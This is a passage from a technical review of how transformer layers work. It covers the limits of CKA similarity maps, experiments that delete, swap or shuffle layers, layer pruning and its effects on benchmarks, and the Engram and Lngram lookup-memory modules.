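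A similarity map also depends on where in the network the measurements are taken. Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in the map of a ResNet, an image network with residual connections. States taken after a residual addition resembled one another, while the values inside the blocks didn't. A transformer map that mixed states from the residual stream with the outputs of attention and MLPs would probably show a similar pattern for the same reason.

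The training data also affect how similar the layers are. Jiang and colleagues trained the same image transformer on two datasets. With the smaller one, the upper layers formed a block of high similarity, but with the larger one, similarity kept falling with distance between layers throughout the stack. The architecture was the same, so it can't be the only cause of the block.

### A few inputs can create a block

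CKA is unaffected by a layer's overall scale but depends on the relative lengths of its states, so a few very long vectors can determine the score. For example, if the points in $X$ and $Z$ are given a third coordinate that is 10 for input 1 and 0 for the other three, their CKA rises from 0 to 0.998. The two layers still arrange the inputs differently in the first two dimensions, but both place input 1 far from the others, and this dominates the score.

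Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks in several large ResNets to this effect. They start from another way of writing linear CKA:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,\langle u_i^X, u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

The principal components $u_i$ describe the main ways in which the inputs differ, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along each. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA is the squared cosine between the two first components. Inside the blocks, one component dominated, and each layer passed it to the next.

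That component came from a small group of images. Most images had small values on it, but some had values orders of magnitude above the median, and their activation vectors also had unusually large norms. In one training run these images had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same network they had white ones. A plain blue image activated the network from the first run more strongly than the photographs did. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the largest values, the blocks disappeared in all three runs of a 164-layer ResNet. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

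The blocks can still point to layers the network hardly needs. An earlier paper, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), had linked them to the first principal component and found that some layers inside a block could be removed with little loss of accuracy. But a map dominated by images with blue backgrounds is poor evidence of how the layers process the other 90% of the images.

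The same thing may happen in language models, because many of them have a few dimensions with values far above the rest, called massive activations or rogue dimensions. Belrose and colleagues found two in Pythia 12B. These two alone could produce an edge at layer 4 in a CKA map of that model, even though the rest of the state changes smoothly from layer to layer.

On the other hand, the image networks that showed blocks were large relative to their training data, unlike Pythia 2.8B, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Using the last token also helps, because the largest activations in a language model often occur at the first token of a text. Some also occur at punctuation marks, though, so a few texts in a batch of 128 that end in a full stop or a line break could be enough to distort the result.

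One could settle this for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B by recomputing the maps, once without the texts that score highest on the first component and once without the largest dimensions. Scaling every state to the same length would be a weaker test. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of CKA based on cosines and another with an RBF kernel, which gives more weight to small distances. The blocks were less pronounced than with linear CKA but still depended on the dominant images. If the blocks in the language models remain after these changes, the case for stages is stronger. If they disappear, the outliers themselves need an explanation, since a model may well use them.

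### How many texts does a map need?

With few inputs and many dimensions, the plain CKA formula gives high scores to layers that have nothing in common. If both layers held independent random numbers in $d$ dimensions, the expected score for $n$ inputs would be about

$$\frac{d}{d + n}.$$

With 128 texts and the 2,560 dimensions of Pythia 2.8B, two unrelated sets of random states would score about 0.95, and with 10,000 texts they would still score about 0.20. The effect is smaller for real states, because most of their variance lies in far fewer directions. But a high score from a small sample is weak evidence of similarity unless it is corrected for this bias.

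The unbiased estimator that Lad and colleagues used corrects this bias, mainly by leaving out each text's dot product with itself. Nguyen and colleagues also used an unbiased estimator and averaged it over many batches of 256 images, which converges to the same value whatever the batch size. The correction does not remove noise. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), similarities between image models became stable with about 10,000 images for linear CKA and 30,000 for a version that emphasises small distances. If the maps of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B were computed from a single batch of 128 texts, their broad blocks could well be real, but the exact layer where a block ends would be uncertain.

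Neither the correction nor a larger sample solves the problem of dominant inputs. In the example with the third coordinate, the score of 0.998 comes from the data themselves, so a million texts would give the same score if a quarter of them had the large value.

### Can CKA change without the function changing?

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*, showed that one can sometimes change a CKA score greatly with little change in the network's behaviour. The third coordinate shows how this is possible. If the next layer gives that coordinate a weight of zero and there is no normalisation, adding it doesn't affect the network's behaviour, but it raises the CKA between $X$ and $Z$ from 0 to almost 1. Adding the coordinate can also lower a score. The CKA between $X$ and a copy of $X$ with the extra coordinate is 0.50 instead of 1, although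 only one input in four has moved.

Unlike a low cosine similarity, a low CKA rules out the possibility that a layer has only been rotated or rescaled as a whole. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) goes further and calls a low CKA "definitive evidence" of a fundamental change in how the inputs relate to one another, which is too strong if a single input can halve the score.

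CKA can also be high when two representations differ in a way that matters to a later layer. Suppose $X$ gains a third coordinate that is 0.1 for inputs 1 and 2 and −0.1 for inputs 3 and 4. The CKA between this version and the original is 0.9999, but a later layer could multiply the new coordinate by 100 and base its whole decision on it, which it couldn't do with the original $X$. The score misses this because CKA weights each direction by its variance, not by how much the next layer has learned to use it. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) adds that a high score doesn't show which features two representations share.

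Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for such a gap between similarity and behaviour in 16 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 reasoning problems and compared states at the last input token across different models, not across layers of the same model. They also split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between two models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. CKA was higher on hard problems, which most models failed, than on easy ones (0.897 versus 0.830), except in mathematics. It was also higher for pairs of models that gave different answers (0.951) than for pairs that agreed (0.906).

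Usama and Chang conclude that the models share a way of encoding the input but not a way of reasoning. The high scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the formula they give is the plain one, which is biased upward on small samples, and the hard and easy groups contain only 201 and 224 problems. With a few thousand dimensions, unrelated random vectors would score about 0.9 on samples of that size. The bias grows as the sample shrinks, which matters for the comparison by answer, where the number of problems varies. It might also contribute to the surprising result that untrained models with random weights resemble one another more (0.864) than trained models do (0.612), which Usama and Chang attribute to the shared architecture. Pairing each problem in one model with a different problem in the other would show how much of any score is bias.

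The low score for the later layers is more reliable, because the bias can only raise scores. The upper layers of different models therefore do arrange the same problems differently. This may not mean that the models reason differently, because the late layers also prepare the output, and the models differ in vocabulary, in the tokens they are about to generate and in their outlier dimensions.

### Checking a map against interventions

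The best protection against these errors is to change the model and check whether the effect matches what the similarity map would lead us to expect. Phang and colleagues did this for their encoders by feeding the state from an intermediate layer directly into the part of the model that produces the answer. Similarity predicted which model could do without its last layers. In RoBERTa, where the upper layers formed a cluster, they could discard the top four layers on a task of classifying Yelp reviews, and accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.5%. In ELECTRA, which mostly had no such cluster, discarding almost any number of layers ruined performance.

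This is encouraging, but an encoder that classifies text as "positive" or "negative" may have determined its answer well before the last layers, while a model that ranks 50,000 tokens probably has more left to compute there. Methods that use similarity to choose which layers to prune depend on the same relationship.

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) averages the CKA between each layer and all the others. Substituting a layer changed the loss more when its average was low, and this held for other texts. Position could explain part of this, because layers at the ends are further from the rest and so tend to have a low average. In the imaginary model of unrelated blocks, the average is about 0.28 for the embedding, 0.75 in the middle and 0.67 at the top. If the end layers are also the most sensitive to substitution, position alone would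 produce the correlation. Repeating the calculation for only the middle layers would remove most of this problem.

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared base models with versions trained for reasoning, using six pairs of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they took 11 points inside every layer and computed CKA between each point and all the others. They then reduced the results to one coordinate per layer, using a method from brain research that places similar regions close together. In each pair, the coordinates differed most between the two versions in a stretch covering 15% to 35% of the layers. They copied the weights of that stretch from the reasoning model into an ordinary instruction-tuned model, with no further training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on a set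 of mathematics problems and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two harder sets.

Copying a stretch of equal width from elsewhere did worse on average. When they instead used the same raw similarities but chose the stretch by how much each layer's row of CKA values had changed, the grafts had lower average accuracy in all 18 comparisons. The stretch selected also depended on the choice of texts. When they located it with the harder problems, it overlapped the original one in only two of six pairs for one set and in none for the other. A CKA table evidently contains useful information about function, but finding the largest change is not enough to extract it.

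They left the final layer out of the profiles, so their method provides little evidence about the top of the stack. In another test, they copied the last eight layers of a reasoning model into a medical model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. Medical accuracy dropped sharply, and the model often repeated itself. Copying layers at intermediate positions that overlapped the selected stretch changed medical accuracy little.

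Without an intervention, the next best evidence comes from combining several measures. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses CKA, linear probes and an estimate of how many dimensions the states occupy to test whether a model represents an abstract rule in the same way when the symbols change. The curves for the three measures differ from model to model, but they all single out some internal layers where the states are more compact and carry more information about the rule. The curve for Gemma 3 12B was noisier, but the paper argues that large activations alone would not also have raised the accuracy of the probes. This argument is fair because a probe can ignore a large dimension that carries no information about the rule. CKA and an uncorrected cosine would be much less independent of each other, since both follow the variance.

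### What does a low score at either end mean?

At the bottom of the stack, a low similarity between the embedding and the state after block 0 depends heavily on how long the embedding is, since block 0 adds practically the same vector whatever that length. If that vector is perpendicular to the embedding and three times as long, the cosine between the states before and after is 0.32. If the embedding is three times as long as the vector instead, the cosine is 0.95. Gemma 2 2B, which multiplies its embeddings by 48, could therefore seem to have a much less active first block than GPT-2 even if the two blocks computed the same thing. (A map of layer outputs, like those for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, starts after block 0 and leaves this step out altogether.)

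CKA is also hard to interpret in the first layers. In Pythia, the embeddings group texts by their last token alone, whereas later states group them by context and by what comes next. A drop in CKA over the first blocks shows that this grouping changes but not why, because joining "mathemat" to "ician" and taking in the topic of the sentence would each cause a drop. If every text ends in the same token, all the embeddings are equal, centring reduces them to zero, and CKA is zero divided by zero. This may be why Usama and Chang report a similarity of exactly 0.000 between the embedding layers of different models, since instruction-tuned models usually receive prompts that end in a fixed marker.

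One could test whether detokenization explains a drop in similarity by comparing the last token of split words with words that are a single token. If the early layers mainly join fragments, the states should change more at the split words, and the difference should fade at about the layer where patching shows the word to be complete. Busigin and Pinter's pairs of split and intact words would suit this comparison well.

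In the last layers, the similarity between a block's input and output can be almost unrelated to the block's effect on the prediction. In the earlier example with three tokens, changing $h$ from $(3, 4, 0)$ to $(3, 4, 12)$ flattened the distribution without reordering the tokens, although the cosine between the two vectors is 0.38. Now suppose the last block changes $(3.5, 3.6, 0)$ to $(3.6, 3.5, 0)$. The top token switches from B to A, although the cosine is 0.9996. A low score for the last block may therefore come from a change in confidence. It may also come from a software library that has already normalised the final state but none of the others.

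Some of this ambiguity goes away if one applies the final normalisation to both states, multiplies them by the unembedding matrix and compares the resulting logits. Directions that affect no token then matter only through their effect on the scale. The comparison still includes the many tokens that have no chance of coming next, so a switch between two close candidates would barely change the result. Detecting such a switch requires comparing the model's predictions with and without the block.

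## What happens when layers are deleted, swapped or reordered?

Running a model without one of its blocks tests whether the model needs that block, which a similarity score can't do. Lad and colleagues tested every block of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on one million tokens from the Pile. Without retraining the models, they zero-ablated each block in turn and, in separate runs, swapped each block with its neighbour. For each run they measured the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction and how often the top token stayed the same.

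### A sturdy middle and fragile ends

The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions when a block away from the two ends was deleted or swapped with the next one. Swapping did less harm than deleting, so a block evidently still does something useful when it runs one step late. For example, deleting block 3 gives the order 1, 2, 4, 5, while swapping it with block 4 gives 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, which only adds block 3 back after block 4.

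Lad and colleagues suggest that some of the blocks' operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. In the normal order, neighbouring blocks A and B add

$$F_A(h) + F_B(h + F_A(h)),$$

and after a swap they add

$$F_B(h) + F_A(h + F_B(h)).$$

Swapping two neighbouring blocks barely changes the sum of their outputs if neither block's output depends much on what the other adds. Blocks that make small changes can easily meet this condition while doing different things, so a harmless swap isn't evidence that the two blocks have the same function.

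Deleting block 0 or swapping it with block 1 ruined the predictions of every model. Their output distributions had high entropy, rather than always favoring the same token.

Swapping the last two blocks had a similar effect in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Lad and colleagues offer two reasons why GPT-2 XL generally behaves more smoothly than Pythia 1.4B. OpenAI trained GPT-2 XL with dropout, and the model has 48 blocks to Pythia's 24, so each block can make a smaller change and there is more room for redundancy. In the second half of GPT-2 XL, an attention layer's output stayed much the same after a swap and resembled the usual output of the layer it had replaced. Pythia's late attention layers were more sensitive to their position.

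The number of blocks can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 small has only 12, fewer than any of the four Pythia models. Dropout is a more plausible explanation. Swapping the last two blocks in the two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout would test this directly. If both versions broke, the next candidates would be tied embeddings or the sequential arrangement of attention and MLP.

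### What does the damage measure?

Deleting a block removes its output and also changes the input of every block above it. If block $k$ is missing and tildes mark the states of the damaged run, the final vector changes by

$$\tilde h^{(L)} - h^{(L)} = -F_k(h^{(k)}) + \sum_{l>k}\big[F_l(\tilde h^{(l)}) - F_l(h^{(l)})\big].$$

The first term is the deleted block's missing output, and the sum is the resulting change in the outputs of all later blocks. For block 0 of Pythia 6.9B, the sum has 31 terms, each from a block that now receives vectors unlike any it received in training. For this reason, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, expected deleting early layers to do more harm, whatever those layers compute.

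Blocks 0 and 1 both still run when they are swapped, so the damage must come from blocks that receive the wrong input. This suggests that the way blocks react to unfamiliar input matters a great deal. Lad and colleagues mention two effects when they explain the damage from deleting block 0. The rest of the network loses access to the current token, and it has to work on unfamiliar vectors. The damage alone doesn't show how much each effect contributes, so it is weak evidence about what block 0 computes.

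At the top of the stack the measurement is cleaner, because no blocks follow and the sum is empty. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed parts of the last layer of Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity on 100 samples from a collection of books:

| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| nothing | 7.60 |
| attention | 7.65 |
| MLP | 12.35 |
| both | 13.37 |

They conclude that the last MLP is effectively part of the classifier that scores the tokens. This fits the finding that late MLP neurons promote and suppress specific tokens. Some of the damage could still come from losing a constant that the MLP adds in every context, and mean ablation would show how much.

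Later blocks can also hide damage by compensating for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair. The copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small do this. The final normalisation may help too, by scaling up the other blocks' outputs when removing a block leaves a shorter vector.

Redundant blocks cause the same problem. Suppose two blocks can each supply the information that the subject of a sentence is a mathematician. Deleting either one alone doesn't hurt the prediction, but deleting both ruins it. Both blocks would therefore seem useless in an experiment that deletes one block at a time.

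Some components may contribute little, though. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that attention heads that attend mainly to the marker at the start of a text are concentrated in the deeper layers, and that removing them leaves accuracy near its original level.

### Shuffling the middle layers

More drastic changes leave a surprising amount intact. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, took Llama 2 7B and changed a stretch of middle layers of varying length, again without retraining. They scored the results on five benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the intact model. From least to most harmful, the changes were:

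| Rank | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | all run on the same input, with averaged outputs, three times over |
| 2 | run in random order |
| 3 | run in reverse order |
| 4 | all run on the same input once, with averaged outputs |
| 5 | skipped |
| 6 | each replaced by a copy of the centre layer |

Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, while Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes of order.

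Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but do different work in it. The shared space is well supported, since a layer could hardly contribute out of order if it couldn't use the vectors it received. Their evidence that the layers do different work is weaker. It relies on the model failing when the middle layers are replaced with copies of the centre one. They report that this repetition made the hidden states drift away from their usual range, but a layer that adds a similar vector many times would cause such drift whether or not its neighbours do different work. The comparison between shuffling and skipping is better evidence, because if the layers added nothing, skipping them would hurt performance no more than shuffling them.

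Looping the averaged layers helped, and the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues think some layers contribute only after others have done their part, like a painter who adds wheels once the car has a body. There is a simpler explanation. Averaging $M$ layers produces

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l} F_l(h),$$

so each layer's addition shrinks by a factor of $M$, and it takes about $M$ loops to restore the total. Adding the outputs instead of averaging them would show whether looping does anything more.

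Sun and colleagues also used cosine similarity to estimate how many layers belong to each end. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, they found four groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the middle layers, and the last one or two layers. In Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the final group was always a single layer. This may be an artefact, because software that normalises only the last hidden state would produce the same result.

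### Choosing layers to prune

Pruning aims to reduce a model's size and the compute it needs to run without much loss of quality. Removing a layer that barely changes the state should leave little mismatch, so an obvious approach is to delete layers whose input and output are similar. Gromov and colleagues measure the angular distance between the state entering a stretch of $n$ layers and the state leaving it, at the last token of each text. They delete the stretch with the smallest distance, then "heal" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning, on at most 328 million tokens. Men and colleagues score each layer separately by its block influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between its input and output, and delete the layers with the lowest scores.

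Both methods mostly remove late layers but keep the last one. In Llama 2 7B, block influence selected layers 21 to 29 for removal and left layers 30 and 31 in place. Gromov and colleagues found that stretches of layers that include the final one usually have the largest distances, and they advise never dropping it. The perplexity test on Llama 2 7B confirms that the final layer matters for prediction, which distance alone can't establish because a large distance could reflect only a change in confidence.

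Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last, a rule that needs no similarity scores. On Llama 2 70B, this failed quickly without healing but did nearly as well as the similarity-based choice after healing. The scores therefore help find a cut that an unhealed model can tolerate, but they add little if the model will be fine-tuned anyway. The recovery also suggests that much of the initial damage came from the mismatch at the cut, although fine-tuning could have taught the remaining layers to do some of what the deleted layers did.

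Scores for single layers also do not account for redundancy between layers. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) considers dependencies between layers when choosing which to remove. It reports that as more layers were removed from Llama 2 7B, performance fell more sharply with competing methods than with its own, particularly on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, and on a set of pronoun puzzles.

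### Which tasks suffer?

The effect of pruning depends heavily on the test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy barely fell until Gromov and colleagues had removed a large share of the layers, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came at 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. After healing, the loss on ordinary web text rose slowly with every layer removed, with no sudden jump.

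A model can keep its MMLU score despite severe damage. When Men and colleagues removed 27% of the parameters from a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score went from 43.2% to 43.4% and its perplexity rose from 8 to 41. The model still picked the right answer from four options about as often as before, but it had become much worse at predicting text.

Pruning hurts a model more when it has to write an answer than when it has to choose one. On XSum, where the task is to summarise a news article in one sentence, Llama 2 7B fell from 19.4 points to 0.7 after losing nine layers. The 13-billion-parameter version lost a similar share of its layers but fell only from 23.5 to 17.6. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate as the model writes. If a pruned model's top token matches the original's 95% of the time and the changes are independent, it has a 0.6% chance of writing the same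 100 tokens. Many of the changes would be harmless, but a wrong digit in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong.

Mathematical performance suffers most consistently. Any amount of pruning lowered Llama 2 70B's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. When Sun and colleagues ran middle layers in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, where they fell more sharply. In one example, the altered model set up the right calculation for the price of some clothes but worked out 3 × 16.50 as 50.50.

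Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations, that deeper layers matter for reasoning or that they matter whenever a model writes many tokens before answering, because errors accumulate. They favour the first, because Llama 2 70B tolerated pruning on a version of MMLU that makes it write out its reasoning before answering. However, the intact model scored only about 43% on that version, compared with about 69% on the ordinary one. If written reasoning doesn't help the intact model, errors in that reasoning may have little effect on the answer. The test is therefore weak evidence against the second explanation.

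They also count HellaSwag as a reasoning task, and performance on it also fell with any pruning. Sun and colleagues class it as a "semantic" task that is less sensitive to layer order. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), deleting a single middle or late layer from Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed its HellaSwag accuracy, while deleting a single early layer lowered it by up to 0.3. These results may differ from the pruning results because deleting one late layer does less damage than deleting many in a row. HellaSwag accuracy could also fall because the model's output distribution gets worse in general, even if its reasoning is unaffected.

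*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing even one layer could sharply lower a model's scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and HumanEval+, a programming test. The layers responsible differed between Qwen and Mistral and between tasks, which is evidence against reasoning having one fixed location. Scores on XSum, a summarisation test, stayed largely stable, so summarising seems to survive small cuts but not the loss of a quarter of the layers.

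### Do the later layers compute anything new?

If the later layers carried out further steps of reasoning, they should build on one another's results. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten problems from GSM8K. They skipped one layer $s$ and measured how much the output of each later layer $l$ changed:

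$$\frac{\lVert F_l(h^{(l)}) - F_l(\tilde h^{(l)})\rVert}{\lVert F_l(h^{(l)})\rVert}.$$

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' outputs a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. However, the second-half layers were about equally important for the prediction itself, and each seems to adjust it without relying much on the others. The small effects are more convincing because the researchers recorded the largest change over all positions and problems, which makes rare interactions easier to find.

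They then skipped layers only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Some decline is inevitable because late layers have fewer attention steps above them to carry their influence to later positions, but that alone wouldn't cause an abrupt change near the middle. From about the same depth, the logit lens also began to agree with the final prediction, and the layers' outputs became smaller relative to the residual stream.

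This experiment used fixed text, so it leaves out an important way that late layers can affect later tokens. When a model writes its own answer, these layers help choose each token, which then becomes part of the input for all the following ones. A layer that only improves the current prediction can therefore still determine whether a long calculation comes out right. This would explain how pruning late layers can ruin GSM8K scores even if those layers do no reasoning themselves.

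Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that harder problems use later layers. The important layers didn't shift upwards when mathematics problems were more difficult, or when questions that require combining several facts involved more steps. The mathematics result is not very surprising, because a harder problem may need a longer written solution rather than more computation per token. The questions that combine facts are a better test, but there were only 20 examples for each number of steps.

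Finally, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the small model best predicted the middle of the large one. They take this to mean that the larger model probably spreads the same computation over more layers. But both models start from the current token and end with a prediction of the next, and gradual progress between these endpoints would produce matching depths even if much of the computation differed. Any additional computation in the larger model would show up in the part of its hidden states that the maps fail to predict.

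### Specialised stages or repeated refinement?

Lad and colleagues contrast two explanations for these results. One is that parts of the model have specialised jobs, an idea Lad and colleagues extend into a sequence of stages by depth. The other, iterative inference, is that each layer improves the same developing prediction, and the layers overlap enough that the model can lose one.

The severe damage from disrupting the first and last layers supports the view that layers specialise, though mismatched inputs account for some of the damage in the first layers. The change around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B also supports specialisation, since the layers before it supply information to later layers and positions, while those after it mostly adjust the current prediction. The good results with shuffled layers support refinement. If layers worked in strict stages, running late-middle layers before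 early-middle ones should have ruined performance. Most benchmarks didn't show this, but the steeper decline on mathematics and science questions suggests that some computations do depend on layer order.

Lad and colleagues compared each MLP's output after a swap with its own normal output and with that of the MLP it had replaced. In roughly the first half of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, when an MLP moved one place earlier, its output was closer to that of the MLP it replaced than to its own normal output. The iterative inference hypothesis predicts this, because it holds that a layer's contribution depends on what the residual stream still lacks. In the second half, each MLP kept producing its usual output, which was nearly perpendicular to that of the MLP it replaced.

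"Refinement" can therefore mean two different things. In the first half of the model, neighbouring MLPs can partly substitute for each other, so the model could survive the loss of a layer because another layer compensates. In the second half, MLPs make distinct contributions to the same prediction, much as Csordás and colleagues found for whole layers, and the model could survive the loss because no single contribution decides the result.

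Lad and colleagues attribute much of the robustness to the residual connections, which let information pass around any block as well as through it. A stack of 32 blocks therefore has $2^{32}$ possible routes from bottom to top. Deleting any block, including block 0, removes half of them, so the number of routes can't explain why the first and last blocks are so much more fragile. Residual connections also don't guarantee robustness. Men and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from two models that have residual connections but don't use ordinary attention. The average benchmark score fell from 41 to 37 in Mamba 2.8B and from 50 to 37 in RWKV 7B.

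Training may also affect how a model divides work among its layers. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics problems did use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same weights at different depths. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on mathematics mostly failed to produce this effect. The fixed division in Llama 3.1 70B may therefore come from learning to predict all kinds of text, much of which more computation would not make predictable.

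## Can other components take over the work of the end layers?

If the early blocks use several steps to join "mathemat" and "ician", a model that gets the joined word from elsewhere should be able to use those steps for other work. Researchers can test this idea on existing models with components that supply short token sequences already joined.

The most direct test is Engram, a memory module that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and the company DeepSeek describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that an ordinary transformer wastes its early layers rebuilding what amounts to a fixed lookup table of names and stock phrases every time it is used.

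### How Engram works

At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three. At "ician" in "The mathematician proved the", these would be "mathemat, ician" and "The, mathemat, ician". Before the lookup, it merges tokens that are variants of the same text, such as "Apple" and "apple" with a space in front, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.

That still leaves roughly ten billion possible pairs, and far more triples, so they can't each have their own row. Engram uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn a sequence of token IDs into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. To reduce the effect of this, Engram has eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table, and joins the 16 rows into one vector $e$. Two pairs get identical vectors only if they share a row in all eight pair tables.

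The retrieved vector depends on nothing but those two or three tokens. A gate therefore compares it with the hidden state $h$, which by then contains some context:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{N(h)\cdot N(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,W_V e.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a row that doesn't suit the context adds little. (The original module also applies a short convolution to the result, mixing in a few earlier positions, but leaving out the convolution barely hurt performance.) The block's attention and MLP then run as usual.

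Cheng and colleagues put the module into blocks 1 and 14 of a 30-block model. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows from cheap memory while block 0 is running. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8%.

### The matched comparison

A huge extra table would probably improve a model whatever the table did, so Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters fixed. Their baseline, MoE-27B, is a mixture of experts, in which each block holds many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. Engram-27B has fewer of these experts and uses the freed parameters for the memory table. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

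| | MoE-27B | Engram-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts per block | 72 | 55 |
| Memory parameters | none | 5.7 billion |
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The lookup table improves results on BBH more than on either set of factual questions, although one would expect it to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the early blocks no longer have to join tokens, which frees depth for other work. They also took an earlier Engram checkpoint with the same pretraining loss as the baseline and trained both models further on long texts. Accuracy at finding several facts hidden in a long text was then 97.0% with Engram and 84.2% without, which they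 attribute to attention having less local work to do.

These results fit the explanation, but a better model could produce them in other ways. A direct test of the claim about attention would compare how much the early heads in the two models attend to the preceding token.

### Does Engram make a model deeper?

Cheng and colleagues offer two measurements as evidence of freed depth. Under the logit lens, Engram's hidden states are closer to its final prediction than the baseline's are, especially in the early blocks. They also computed CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other. For each Engram layer $j$, they took the five most similar baseline layers and averaged their positions, weighted by the similarities $s_{ij}$:

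$$a_j = \frac{\sum_i s_{ij}\,i}{\sum_i s_{ij}}.$$

This is Engram's effective depth, and it exceeds $j$ over a wide range of layers. For example, block 4 of Engram-27B lines up with about block 11 of the baseline. The paper concludes that Engram is "functionally equivalent to increasing the model's effective depth".

The averaging slightly inflates the effective depth of the first few blocks. If we compared a model with itself, the five layers most similar to block 0 would probably be blocks 0 to 4, giving block 0 an effective depth of 2. This bias should be mostly gone by block 4, so it can't explain a shift of seven layers. A larger worry is that middle layers tend to resemble one another. If block 4 of Engram is about equally similar to ten baseline layers, small differences determine which five are averaged. Aligning two baseline models from separate training runs would show how far the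 index moves by chance.

Even an exact alignment wouldn't show that the blocks are functionally equivalent. The hidden states in this test come from the last tokens of named entities, exactly where a lookup should help. If Engram's memory supplies a vector for "Alexander the Great" at block 1, its states will group by entity early, as the baseline's do later. But by block 11 the baseline may have done other processing that Engram hasn't done by block 4, and CKA might not detect the difference.

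The logit lens result has a similar gap. A table indexed by the last three tokens can store which tokens usually come next, so after "Alexander the" it could push the state towards "Great". This would bring the state closer to the final prediction without the table doing any of the early blocks' work.

A stronger test would be to take the state after block 4 of Engram-27B, pass it through a learned linear map into the baseline after block 11, and check whether the baseline's remaining blocks can complete the prediction. Another would be to remove a block from Engram-27B and check whether it still performs as well as the baseline.

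### Taking a block away

Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Lngram*, with a variant of Engram that replaces tokens with symbols computed from the hidden state. It multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix, keeps only the sign of each resulting number, and packs every four signs into one of 16 symbols. It then looks up sequences of two and three symbols. Each group has only 4,096 possible triples, so every sequence can have its own row without hashing. Because the symbols come from hidden states, the method also works on images.

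In a 24-block model with 2 billion parameters, CKA put the middle layers of Lngram about two to three layers ahead of the baseline. The logit lens showed a lower KL divergence in most layers, but a higher one at the very bottom. Zheng and colleagues then trained a version with 23 blocks:

| | HellaSwag | MMLU | SciQ | WinoGrande | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 24 blocks | 43.9 | 24.4 | 68.3 | 52.7 | 68.0 | 51.5 |
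| Engram, 24 blocks | 44.2 | 25.0 | 69.8 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 52.3 |
| Lngram, 24 blocks | 44.8 | 26.2 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 69.3 | 52.9 |
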